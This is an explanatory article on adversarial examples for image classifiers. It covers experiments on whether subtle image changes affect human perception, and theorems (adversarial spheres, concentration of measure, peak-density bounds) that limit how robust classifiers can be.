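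An attack algorithm made these images specifically to get those labels, and Zhou and Firestone note that a small object is sometimes visible near the centre, so the result does not show that people see robins in random static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that such agreement between people and networks is weak and often comes from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

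#### Line drawings

Dai and Gifford also apply the result in reverse, arguing that if a small change can erase the meaning of an image, a small change can also supply it. They give line drawings as an example, showing that the same few lines make a parachute appear whether they are drawn over a photograph or over random static.

When the size of a change is the number of values changed, the pixel count of a line drawing grows at about the same rate as Theorem 1's limit. A one-pixel-wide square outline with sides of 100 pixels covers 396 pixels. Doubling the resolution quadruples the number of pixels in the image, but the outline, still one pixel wide, covers 796 pixels, about twice as many as before. Theorem 1's limit also doubles, apart from a small constant.

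Euclidean length fits less well. Drawn in white on black, the smaller outline changes 1,188 colour values by the full range, which gives a length of 34.5. At twice the resolution the length is 48.9, and it keeps growing with the square root of n. At high bit depths, the limit in Theorem 3 stays near 3.3 at any resolution. A fainter outline has a smaller length. At 224 by 224 pixels and 16 bits, one with a tenth of full contrast comes close to the limit, and people can see it on a plain background. But the contrast has to keep falling as the resolution rises, and such a faint line may be invisible against static. Dai and Gifford leave open what kind of small change could carry meaning in this case.

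The reversed reading also needs care because the unlabelled images are the exempt class. Theorem 1 implies that most labelled images are close to some unlabelled image, but not that a typical unlabelled image is close to a labelled one. In the earlier example, most of A is one change away from B, but a typical image in B is about 12,500 changes away from A. The parachute drawn on static is therefore evidence about human vision that does not follow from Theorem 1.

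### Small changes that affect what people see

Experiments on people start from photographs, so they show how sensitive human labels are on the images people care about. They do not test the theorem, because it is mostly about images close to static.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people on three choices: cat or dog, spider or snake, and broccoli or cabbage. They first added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blurring of the eye, then altered the images in ways that fooled all ten at once. In the main test, they changed no pixel value by more than 32 brightness levels out of 255. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns to interrupt further processing.

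As a control, some images had the same change added upside down, which is just as large but has almost no effect on networks. In the cat and dog task, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the attacked images than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on the controls. In another test, which allowed slightly larger changes, of up to 40 levels, neither available answer was right. A participant might see an aeroplane, altered to look like a dog to networks, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the attacker's label more often than chance in all three groups, so the changes did more than make the images harder to recognise.

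The changes generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, looked for weaker effects, also without a time limit. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. In three such experiments, each with nearly 400 people, the largest change to any value ranged from 2 to 16 levels.

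Participants' choices matched the networks' about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. In the experiment where the two versions pointed to different wrong classes, they matched the attack 52% of the time at 2 levels, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the images. The effect on people is real but very small, and it does not change the label they give an image. They made few mistakes when naming a single altered image, even at 16 levels.

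Gaziv and colleagues produced much larger effects by attacking networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images until small changes no longer cause errors. They showed the resulting images to 119 participants for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. When the changes had Euclidean length 30 and were designed on a network trained against changes of length 3, about 90% of answers differed from the original category. Changes of the same length designed on an ordinary network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

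The attacks could also steer people towards a chosen category. At length 30, participants picked the target 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. When the attack started from uniform random noise, they picked it 70% of the time. Of all the results in these experiments, this is the closest to Dai and Gifford's idea that a small change can make noise meaningful. But participants were not given the option to answer "nothing", and for some categories the altered noise often did not look convincing.

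The table converts the limits on single values to Euclidean lengths, using the image size of 256 by 256 pixels that Veerabadran and colleagues report. The figure of 4 to 9 points in the first row also comes from their paper. Its first experiment has the same tasks, budget and numbers of participants as the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, and appears to use the same data.

| Experiment | Viewing time | Limit on the change | Euclidean length | Effect on people |
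|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63–71 ms | 32 levels per value | up to 56 | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the flipped change |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | unlimited | 2 levels per value | up to 3.5 | 52% choose the attacker's version (chance is 50%) |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | unlimited | 16 levels per value | up to 28 | few errors in naming the image |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 ms | length 30 | 30 | about 90% no longer name the original category |

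The changes in the last two rows are similar in length but have very different results. The arrangement of a change affects human perception far more than its size. Experiments with ordinary networks had not revealed most of this sensitivity, and Gaziv and colleagues point out that their own figures are also lower bounds, since better models of human vision might yield shorter changes that work.

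So far, the changes that work on photographs are longer than the limit the theorem sets for most labelled images. That limit is 6.3 at 8 bits and 224 by 224 pixels, whereas the best attack that Gaziv and colleagues found needed a length of about 9 to move even 10% of answers to the chosen category. We would expect this if photographs sit unusually deep inside the regions that people label, but it could also mean that nobody has found the most effective changes.

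Such a change also may not count as fooling anyone. If most people see a dog in what was a picture of a cat, it may now be a picture of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the judgement of people with unlimited time as correct. Dai and Gifford conclude that a classifier meant to agree with people should change its answer when theirs changes, even if the change to the image is small.

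Hardening a network does not by itself make it agree with people about what an image shows. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of four hardened ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree. Sixty people then chose between the two disputed labels. Each classifier matched people's choices on its own disputed pictures between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. These figures had to average 50%, because every choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers. They show only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest.

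The stronger evidence comes from 17 other hardened classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

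## Classifiers with a small region of error

Theorem 1 counts every possible image equally, so the count is mostly static and photographs hardly affect it. Several theorems from 2018 and 2019 use probability mass instead, so they apply to the examples a classifier is likely to be given. They require the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, to be large enough, but a mass of 1% or far less is often sufficient. If the examples are spread out in the right way, nearly all of them are then close to the error region.

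### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, designed an artificial task so that they would know the distribution of the examples exactly. Each example is a point in a space of N = 500 dimensions. Half the examples come from a sphere of radius 1 and half from a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and every point on a sphere is equally likely. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A rule that compares the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 is always correct, and no change shorter than 0.15 can fool it.

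They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then looked for mistakes with an attack that moves a point in small steps, each chosen to make the network's answer worse, and puts the point back on its sphere after every step. The final point could therefore have come up as a real example, and it has the same true label as the original. This means that any mistakes the attack finds cannot be explained by some researchers' proposal that adversarial examples occur because they lie outside the distribution of real data.

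Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no mistakes, though a failed attack does not prove there are none.

A simpler network shows how mistakes can be very rare and still lie close to typical points. It squares a point's coordinates, measured along axes that it learns, multiplies each square by a coefficient and adds up the results, classifying the point as "inner" if the total is below 1. This rule is free of errors only if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients lay outside that range, yet the network again made no mistakes on 20 million new points. A typical point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates,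 so coefficients that are too high and too low average out. An attacker can cause a mistake by shifting the length into the coordinates with the worst coefficients.

With unlimited training data, the same network learned 500 correct coefficients. But when Gilmer and colleagues started another run from correct coefficients, the attack could find mistakes again after 1,000 training steps. Training lowers the average loss, a measure of how far the answers are from the truth, and it continued to do so in this run even as the loss on the worst cases rose.

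### The limit for any classifier on the sphere

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that does not depend on the network. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share a of the inner sphere. Of all regions with that mass, the one farthest from a random point on average is a spherical cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. On a sphere of radius 1, each coordinate of a random point follows approximately a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√N. A cap of mass a therefore begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√N above the equator, and most of the sphere is close to the equator. This gives

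average distance to the nearest mistake ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√N.

For a = 1%, the limit is 0.10 when N = 500 and 0.006 when N = 150,528, the number of values in a 224 by 224 colour image.

They compared the limit with 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. The training sets ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. At several stages of each network's training, they used a million points to estimate its error rate and 100 points to estimate the average distance to a mistake. The distances were always close to the limit, so the mistakes were about as far from typical points as any region of the same mass could be. On this task, a network can therefore gain much robustness only by making fewer mistakes.

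The comparison leaves out networks whose error rates were too low to measure with a million points, including the one that made no mistakes in 20 million tries. That network can still be checked roughly. Half of its test points were on the inner sphere, so its error rate there is probably below 3 in 10 million, which puts the limit at 0.22 or more. Its mistakes were at most 0.18 away, somewhat closer than the limit requires.

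Most misclassified points are also close to a correctly labelled point, by the same inequality. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on the spheres, no feature reveals that an adversarial example has been tampered with.

### The general theorem

The only property of the sphere that this argument needs is concentration of measure. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* extends the result to every space with that property. It uses the concentration function α(e), the largest share of the space that can remain uncovered after a set with at least half the mass is expanded by e. A normal Lévy family is a series of spaces, one for each N, for which

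α(e) ≤ k₁ exp(−k₂e²N)

with the same constants k₁ and k₂ throughout. The name honours Paul Lévy, who showed that spheres have this property. The definition assumes a scale on which typical distances stay about the same as N grows.

Besides spheres, the known examples include Gaussian space, the cube, the solid ball and the set of all orderings of N objects. Any distribution with independent values also qualifies if distance is measured as the share of values changed. This includes images whose pixels are drawn independently, each from its own distribution, but not photographs, because their neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

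The proof expands the error region twice. Let its mass be a, and choose a distance e₁ for which α(e₁) is less than a.

1. *Expanding the error region by e₁ covers more than half the mass.* Suppose it did not. The uncovered points would then have at least half the mass, so expanding them by e₁ would leave out at most α(e₁). That is less than a, so the expansion would have to reach into the error region. Some uncovered point would then be within e₁ of a mistake, which contradicts its being uncovered.
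2. *Expanding the result by a further distance e₂ covers all but α(e₂).* This follows directly from the definition of α, because the set now has more than half the mass.

In a normal Lévy family, the total distance needed to cover all but a share g of the examples is at most

(√ln(k₁/a) + √ln(k₁/g)) / √(k₂N).

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* prints the theorem with both logarithms under a single root. That gives a shorter distance than the proof supports, and the Gaussian case shows that the printed version is wrong.

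In Gaussian space, where each value has standard deviation 1, α(e) is exactly 1 − Φ(e). For a 1% error region, the two steps give distances of 2.33 to reach half the space and 4.65 to reach 99%, whatever N is. A half-space needs exactly these distances, so the bounds are tight. The exponential formula, with k₁ = k₂ = ½ and distances converted to the same scale, gives a slightly longer distance of 5.59 to reach 99%. The printed version of the formula gives 3.96, which is too short for a half-space.

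For N = 150,528, a change of 4.65 is 1.2% of the length of a typical point. Spread evenly, it shifts each value by about a hundredth of a standard deviation.

The proof uses only the mass of the error region, so the region could be any set of unwanted outcomes. For example, if a classifier gives the label "speed limit" to 1% of the examples in such a space, small changes can make it give most of the others that label too.

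### Random black-or-white images

Diochnos and colleagues calculated exact figures for images made of N random bits, with distance measured by the number of bits changed. By Harper's theorem, the error region that grows most slowly is a Hamming ball, such as the images with the fewest white pixels. In a random 224 by 224 image, the number of white pixels has a standard deviation of √N/2, or 112. A ball containing 1% of images ends 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so changing about 261 pixels per image is enough to bring half of all images into it.

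| Increase in the error rate | Limit for large N | Limit for every N | Changes at 224 by 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 50% | 1.17√N | 1.52√N | 262 to 340 |
| 1% to 99% | 2.34√N | 3.04√N | 524 to 681 |

Diochnos and colleagues found that the figures for large N are already close to accurate at N = 1,000. Changing about 1% of the pixels in 224 by 224 images is therefore enough to reduce a classifier's accuracy from 99% to 1%.

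These bits are independent and equally likely to be black or white, but the general theorem does not need them to be equally likely. Talagrand's inequality gives a limit of about 3.03√N for going from 1% to 99% whenever the values are independent, whatever their distributions.

### Dohmatob's "no free lunch" theorem

In *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2019) applied the argument to each class distribution separately. The name "no free lunch" comes from an earlier result by Tsipras and colleagues about a single artificial problem.

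The theorem compares two measures of how much one distribution differs from another. Transport cost is how far probability mass has to move, in root-mean-square distance, to turn one distribution into the other by the most efficient route. Relative entropy measures how much the probabilities themselves change. If we keep only the part of a distribution inside a set of mass a and scale it back up to 1, the relative entropy is ln(1/a). A class distribution satisfies Talagrand's transport inequality with noise level σ if, for every other distribution,

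transport cost ≤ σ√(2 × relative entropy).

Now suppose that a classifier mislabels a share a of the class, and that a share s is safe because it lies more than e from any mistake. Moving from the whole class distribution to the mislabelled part costs at most σ√(2 ln(1/a)), and moving to the safe part costs at most σ√(2 ln(1/s)). Moving directly from one part to the other costs at least e, because every safe example is at least that far from every mistake. A detour through the whole class cannot be cheaper than the direct route, so

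e ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/a)) + σ√(2 ln(1/s)).

Write e* for the first term on the right. Solving for s gives, for any e above e*,

s ≤ exp(−(e − e*)² / 2σ²).

This is why Dohmatob calls e* the critical value. For changes up to that size, the formula gives no information. Beyond it, the limit on accuracy falls as fast as the tail of a bell curve, and at twice e* accuracy under attack cannot exceed the original error rate. For an error rate of 1%, e* is 3.03σ. At most half the class is safe from changes of 4.21σ, and at most 1% from changes of 6.07σ. In Gaussian space, the exact figures for half and 1% are 2.33σ and 4.65σ, so the more general limits are looser.

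The transport inequality holds for Gaussian distributions stretched by different amounts in different directions, with σ equal to the largest standard deviation in any direction. It also holds for spheres, with σ close to the radius divided by √N. The theorem therefore covers the two-sphere result, though with a weaker constant. For 1% error on the inner sphere, it bounds the average distance to a mistake by 0.19, compared with 0.10 from the cap argument.

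Dohmatob also states a version for the largest-change norm, with a threshold √N times smaller, but this version is false in general. Suppose each of 3,072 values follows the standard bell curve and a classifier errs whenever the first value exceeds 2.33. According to the formula, changes of 0.11 per value should leave at most 1% of the examples safe. But this moves the first value by only 0.11, so nearly 99% stay safe. The proof relies on the attacker always being able to spread a Euclidean change evenly over all the values, which is impossible if the classifier uses only one of them. The Euclidean threshold, e*, does hold in general for the largest-change norm.

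Dohmatob tested the smaller threshold on simulated data in which the two classes differ slightly in every value. An accurate classifier then has to combine many values, so an attacker can spread the change across them. Accuracy collapsed near the predicted threshold. A network trained on MNIST showed a similar collapse, but that alone does not show that handwritten digits satisfy the transport inequality.

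### How the distance grows as errors become rarer

All these limits weaken as the error region shrinks, but only slowly. The table gives the distances for Gaussian space with standard deviation 1.

| Error rate | Half of all examples are within | 99% are within |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 5.42 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 9.26 | 11.6 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 21.3 | 23.6 |

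A classifier with a 1% error rate has to make about 6,000 times fewer mistakes to double the distance in the second column. For half the examples to be safe from changes a tenth as long as a typical point, the error rate must be below about 1.5 in 100 million with 3,072 values, and below about 10⁻³²⁹ with 150,528 values. No test set could confirm the second rate. According to *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, all normal Lévy families behave this way. Unless the error rate falls exponentially with N, the distance to a mistake becomes negligible compared with typical distances.

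The limit does not apply to a classifier whose error rate is exactly zero, because there is no error region to expand. On the two spheres, the rule that compares the distance from the centre with 1.15 keeps its margin of 0.15 in any number of dimensions. A classifier with a 1% error rate is limited to 0.10 at N = 500, and to less as N grows.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust classifier for this task, which uses only the distances between examples. Two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about √2 (1.41) apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. If we link every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above √2, the inner points form one tightly connected group and the outer points have no links. A small change to a new point does not alter this pattern. The paper also notes that standard networks are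 extremely difficult to make robust on this task when N is large, even though robust classifiers exist.

### Why the shape of the distribution matters

Unlike photographs, spheres and standard Gaussian distributions have the same spread in every direction. Diochnos and colleagues point out that their results do not cover the distributions that produce images. For the same reason, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, doubts that the sphere result alone explains practical adversarial examples, and adds that real data may lie near a structured surface with far fewer dimensions.

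Unequal spread can make the limits useless even if the theorem still holds. Suppose the 224 by 224 colour images of a class differ mainly in overall brightness. Each is the same picture with a common shift added to all its values and independent noise added to each value. The shift has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the noise 0.01. The standard deviation along the brightness direction is then 0.1√N, or 38.8. If a classifier errs only on the brightest 1% of these images, a typical image is about 90 from the nearest mistake, although two random images are only about 45 apart on average. If the classifier instead errs on the 1% with the highest noise in one pixel value relative to its neighbours, a typical image is only a few hundredths from a mistake.

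Both classifiers have the same error rate on the same images, yet one is thousands of times more robust. Dohmatob's theorem applies because the distribution is Gaussian. But σ is 38.8 and the threshold is 118, which is too large to rule out either classifier.

Impossibility results can fail for a different reason when a class is made up of separate groups. Suppose 1% of the ox photographs are extreme close-ups that look nothing like the rest, and a classifier mislabels exactly those. The other photographs can then be as far from an error as they are from a close-up. Expanding the error region slightly adds almost no probability mass, because hardly any photographs lie between the two groups.

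Gilmer and colleagues did not claim that their limit applies to real images. On MNIST, they constructed a 1% error region that was about five times as far from typical digits as an ordinary network's errors are.

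## Classes spread over the continuous cube

Shafahi and colleagues (ICLR 2019) proved a theorem that, unlike those about the error region, applies even to a classifier that never errs. It concerns examples drawn from the class distribution, so images of static do not dominate the count. It requires only that the label's class region fill at most half of the cube, but the examples must be spread widely through the cube.

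### Peak density

The peak density U of a class is the maximum density of its distribution over the cube. A class of pure static is uniformly distributed, with density 1 everywhere, so it has U = 1, the lowest possible value. A class spread evenly over a set of volume v has U = 1/v. The dusk images have a volume of 10^−3,072, so their U is 10^3,072.

If the peak density is U, a set of volume v can contain at most a share Uv of the examples, so a bound on the set's volume also bounds its probability.

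### The theorem for Euclidean changes

Take any classifier whose region for the class fills at most half of the cube, and draw an example of that class at random. With probability at least

1 − U exp(−πe²)/(2πe),

the classifier either mislabels the example or gives some image within Euclidean distance e of it a label other than the true class of the example.

With U = 1 and e = 2, the bound is exp(−4π)/(4π), or about 2.8 in ten million, so at most one example in 3.6 million is both correctly labelled and safe. N does not appear in the formula. In a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of length 2 spread evenly over all the values moves each one by 1.3 brightness levels.

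With U = 1, the classifier gets at least half of the examples wrong before any change is made, because they fill the whole cube and it gives their label to at most half of it. A perfect classifier is possible only if U is at least 2, since all the examples have to fit inside the region with their label. Even at U = 2, at most 1% of examples are safe from changes of length 1.04, and at most one in 1.8 million is safe from changes of length 2.

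It is less clear what such a change proves about a perfect classifier. If one class fills half of the cube and other classes fill the rest, every image across the boundary belongs to another class, and the classifier labels it correctly. The theorem then shows that the classes are close together, not that the classifier is flawed.

Two classes can be far apart only if at least one of them is small. Ismailov, Kanel-Belov and Ivlev (2023), in *Dimension-free estimates on distances between subsets of volume ε*, showed that two sets of volume v in the cube are at most 2√(ln(1/v)/π) apart in any number of dimensions, even though the average distance between two random points grows without limit as the dimension increases. If every ox photograph were at least 10 away from every photograph of a traffic light, at least one of the two classes would have to fill less than 10^−34 of the cube.

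### The proof

The proof starts with all the images that do not get the class's label, which fill at least half of the cube, and expands this set by e. There is no simple description of the sets that grow slowest in the cube, because the best shape (if one exists) depends on both the volume and e. Shafahi and colleagues therefore carry over a bound from Gaussian space, using the map that shrinks distances by a factor of at least √(2π). The expanded set fills at least Φ(√(2π)e) of the cube.

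The second step bounds the volume of the safe images, which are those the expanded set misses. They fill at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)e). A standard estimate for the tail of the bell curve,

1 − Φ(t) < exp(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)),

turns this into exp(−πe²)/(2πe). In the third step, multiplying by U gives the largest share of the class that could lie among the safe images.

The latest version of the paper has 2π instead of π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this a typo and give the formula with π. The error comes from the appendix, where the tail estimate is missing the ½ in its exponent. The brightness classifier shows that the printed formula is false. For large images, about 2.1 in a trillion possible images are dark and stay dark under every change of length 2, but the upper bound from the printed formula is less than one in a trillion.

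The version that Shafahi and colleagues submitted for review and their 2018 project page both have the right exponent but omit e from the denominator, which makes the formula wrong for small changes.

### How spread out is spread out enough?

Suppose the images in a class are uniformly distributed over a box, so that each pixel value is independent and spans the same fraction of its range. The table gives the smallest fraction for which the theorem provides any guarantee.

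| Share of each value's range in use | U at 32 by 32 | Length needed at 32 by 32 | Length needed at 224 by 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 × 10^13 | 3.0 | 21.9 |
| 90% | 4 × 10^140 | 10.1 | 71 |
| 50% | 10^925 | 26 | 182 |
| 10% | 10^3,072 | 47 | 332 |

Two random images are about 23 apart at the smaller size and 158 at the larger. The theorem therefore does not apply to small changes when a class uses half of each value's range. Even a class that uses 90% of the range, whose images look like static to a person, has a U with 141 digits.

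The growth with image size is partly real. If the 90% box sits in the dark corner of the cube, with all values between 0 and 0.9, a typical example is 0.05√N from the brightness classifier's boundary, which is 19 for 224 by 224 colour images. A class that fills half of the cube cannot have such a margin.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate the bound in terms of the mean squared error γ = e²/N, the average squared change per value, so the exponential becomes exp(−πNγ). If U stays bounded as images grow, any fixed γ, however small, is eventually enough to fool nearly every example. But a class that uses a share s of each value's range has U = s^−N, so the bound is informative only if γ exceeds roughly ln(1/s)/π. For s = 0.9, that is a typical shift of 47 brightness levels per value. With the volumes they measured for real image classes, the bound is uninformative at the sizes of change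 that fool networks.

U can also be misleadingly high. Suppose 99% of a class is spread evenly over half of the cube and the other 1% are near-copies of one picture, packed into a volume of 10^−1,000. The copies raise U to about 10^998, which makes the formula useless, even though the other 99% of examples are as fragile as they would be without the copies. Applying the proof to those 99% alone restores the guarantee for them. This fix fails only if most of the class's examples lie in a tiny volume.

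### Changing only some of the values

For an attacker who can change at most k values, by any amount, Shafahi and colleagues use Talagrand's inequality instead of the map from Gaussian space. The classifier fails on a random example with probability at least

1 − 2U exp(−k²/N).

With U = 2 and 224 by 224 colour images, 950 changes are enough for 99% of the class. For finite image spaces, a stronger result by Dai and Gifford lowers this number to 634. They showed that the images in an interesting class that are robust to 2 + c√N changes fill less than exp(−2c²) of image space, so these images make up at most U exp(−2c²) of the examples. Dai and Gifford also give 634 as the number for the class region itself.

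Unlike Dai and Gifford's theorem about class regions, both guarantees weaken for small classes because of the factor U. This factor accounts for classifiers that assign a class a region far larger than the set of its real examples, as the brightness classifier does for dusk.

Sparse changes can also be harder to see than their size suggests. Shafahi and colleagues show a photograph of an ox that a network labels "traffic light" after an attack. An attack that limits the largest change to any value leaves visible marks in the smooth sky, while one that limits the number of changed pixels leaves marks in the grass, where they blend in.

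### At least one fragile example

A much weaker conclusion needs much less of the class. Suppose we only want to know that some example, perhaps a single one, has a differently labelled image within distance e. The peak density then drops out, and what counts is the volume of the support, the set where the class's density is above zero. If the class region fills less than half of the cube, a support of volume

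½ exp(−πe²)

or more is enough.

The proof expands the support, whereas the main theorem's proof expands everything outside the class region. Once the expanded support fills more than half of the cube, it no longer fits inside the class region, so some example must be within e of an image with another label. For sparse changes, the support's required volume is exp(−2(k − √(N ln 2/2))²/N), provided k is at least √(N ln 2/2), which is about 228 for 224 by 224 colour images.

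For e = 10, a class can fail the condition even though the required volume is only about 2 × 10^−137. A box of that volume in the space of 224 by 224 colour images has sides of 0.998, so the class would have to use 99.8% of every value's range. At 32 by 32, it would have to use 90%. Shafahi and colleagues point out that with e = √N the condition holds for any class that contains a box with sides of 0.043, but a change of length √N is enough to turn any image into any other. They caution that a bound can be active even when the change is not small.

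### Why the largest-change norm escapes

Many attacks limit the largest change to any single value. Prescott and colleagues use a limit of 8/255, or eight brightness levels, for CIFAR-10. The Euclidean formula also holds in this norm, because the largest change is never greater than the Euclidean length. But with e = 8/255 and U = 2, its lower bound on the probability is about −9, which is uninformative because no probability is below zero.

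A better proof would not help much, because some classes allow a classifier that is robust on most examples. Suppose a classifier labels an image by whether one value, say the red level of the top left pixel, exceeds ½, and the two true classes are exactly the halves of the cube that this rule separates. An attacker who may shift every value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, gains nothing from shifting the other N − 1 values. Only examples whose chosen value is within 0.031 of ½ are at risk, so about 94% of each class is safe, for images of any size.

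The one-value classifier is almost the best possible in this setting. With the exact bell curve in place of the tail estimate, the proof shows that no division of the cube into two equal halves keeps more than 93.73% of both halves safe at 8/255. This classifier falls short of that bound by less than 0.01 percentage points. Prescott and colleagues proved the matching result for standard Gaussian data, where the set that grows most slowly in the ℓ∞ norm is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to one coordinate axis.

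The brightness classifier, which does well against Euclidean changes, fails on almost every image here. Shifting every value by 8/255 moves the average by the same amount, which for 32 by 32 colour images is six standard deviations of the average. About two dark images in a billion keep their classification after this shift. Under Euclidean changes of length 0.5, by contrast, about 8% of images keep their classification with the brightness classifier, and none do with the one-value classifier.

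The smaller the region a class fills, the larger the share of its examples that must lie close to another label. A classifier with 1,000 labels gives at least one of them a thousandth of the cube or less. If a class evenly fills a region of that size, at least 23% of its examples are within 8/255 of a point with another label, by the exact version of the bound. For a region of volume 10^−1,000, the figure is at least 99.5%. Dai and Gifford's Theorem 1 gives no useful limit in this norm, whatever the region's size.

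Shafahi and colleagues also have a theorem for classes on a sphere of radius 1, where they find the guarantees in the largest-change norm much stronger. Let V be the peak density relative to the uniform distribution on the sphere. The share of a class that is safe from changes of length e, measured along the surface, is then at most

V√(π/8) exp(−(N − 1)e²/2).

For V = 2 and N = 150,528, a change of 0.008 is enough to fool the classifier on 99% of the class, and no single coordinate can move by more than that. This result looks strong largely because coordinates on that sphere are small. A typical coordinate is only 0.0026 from zero, so 0.008 is three times the typical size. A classifier that uses the sign of one coordinate is about as hard to fool there, relative to the spread of that coordinate's values, as it would be with Gaussian data.

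### Bigger digits and harder pictures

If U were the same for small and large images, the theorem would imply that large images are far easier to attack relative to their size. To test whether extra pixels alone have this effect, Shafahi and colleagues created "big MNIST" by replacing each pixel of a 28 by 28 handwritten digit with a block of b by b identical pixels.

They proved that enlarging the digits does not change the fundamental limit on robustness. Suppose the width and height are each multiplied by b. If every classifier for the original digits fails on at least a certain share of a class under changes of length e, then every classifier for the enlarged digits fails on at least the same share under changes of length b × e. The converse also holds. The change per value is the same in both cases, because the enlarged image has b² times as many values, and making the same change to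 each of them multiplies the total length by b.

The proof turns a classifier for one image size into a classifier for the other. Any classifier for large digits can classify small digits if the image is enlarged first. Enlarging turns a change of length e into one of length b·e, so a change that fools the combined classifier also fools the large-digit classifier once it is enlarged. In the other direction, a classifier for small digits can classify large ones if each block is first averaged back to one pixel. Averaging reduces a change of length b·e to e or less.

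Shafahi and colleagues explain the result by saying U grows just fast enough to cancel the shrinking exponential. Strictly speaking, U is infinite for big MNIST, because the set of images made of blocks of identical pixels has zero volume. Their explanation makes sense if we add a little independent noise to each pixel.

Trained networks did not all follow the theorem. With ordinary training, networks for 56 by 56 and 112 by 112 digits were much easier to fool than a network for the original size. Shafahi and colleagues blame the training, since the theorem's limit on robustness had not fallen. After adversarial training, the distance needed to fool a network doubled with each doubling of the image's side, as the theorem predicts for the limit, and accuracy collapsed once perturbations exceeded a certain length. They suspect that these networks were close to the fundamental limit.

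The doubling is weak evidence for that, because it can occur however far a network is from the limit. If we put block averaging in front of any network for 28 by 28 digits so that it accepts larger images, doubling the side of the image doubles the distances needed to fool it. Adversarial training may simply have taught the larger networks to average.

A second comparison holds the number of values almost fixed. Digits at 56 by 56 have N = 3,136 and CIFAR-10 images have N = 3,072, and both collections have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so the number of values cannot explain the difference. Shafahi and colleagues attribute it at least partly to peak density, because neighbouring pixels are less alike in CIFAR-10 and its classes should therefore be more spread out and have a lower U. On their project page, they suggest that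 complex image classes might have a U low enough for a "highly non-trivial" bound.

They did not measure U for either collection, and the two collections also differ in ways unrelated to U. Telling cats from dogs is harder than telling a 3 from a 7, and a network that relies on fragile cues for the harder task will be easier to fool whatever the theoretical limit is. The experiment is good evidence against dimension as the sole cause of vulnerability, but much weaker evidence that CIFAR-10 has a worse fundamental limit.

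### Attacks aimed at a chosen label

All of these theorems assume that the attacker will accept any wrong label. An attacker who wants a particular label, such as "speed limit", has to reach a region that may be far smaller than half of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to these targeted attacks in 2026.

They expand the target region twice, as in the general theorem about error regions. If the region has volume V, expanding it by

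√(ln(1/V)/π)

is enough to make it fill at least half of the cube. Expanding it by a further e then covers all but exp(−πe²) of the cube. With probability at least 1 − U exp(−πe²), a random example of any other class is therefore within the combined distance of the target region.

| Volume of the target region | Extra distance |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.86 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.48 |
| 10^−6 | 2.10 |
| 10^−100 | 8.6 |
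| 10^−1,000 | 27 |

The extra distance does not depend on N. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that it becomes negligible relative to the length of the untargeted attack as images grow. This is true in their comparison, which fixes the mean squared error of the untargeted attack, so that its length grows like √N. But under the theorem's assumptions, the untargeted attack never has to be that long. With U = 2, this version of the bound gives a length of 1.30 for changing the label of 99% of a class to any other label, and 2.78 for moving them to a chosen label that covers a thousandth of the cube. The ratio is 2.1 for every image size, or 4.6 in mean squared error.

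They also measured how much an image must change to fool trained networks, using photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and AI-generated pictures that the networks had to match to the generator that made them. For each image size, they took the network that was hardest to fool and found the mean squared error at which 90% of attacks succeeded. The last two columns of the table show their figures converted to Euclidean lengths.

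| Pictures | Error ratio, targeted to untargeted, at 64 by 64 | Same at 400 by 400 | Extra length at 64 by 64 | Same at 400 by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Food | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| AI-generated | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

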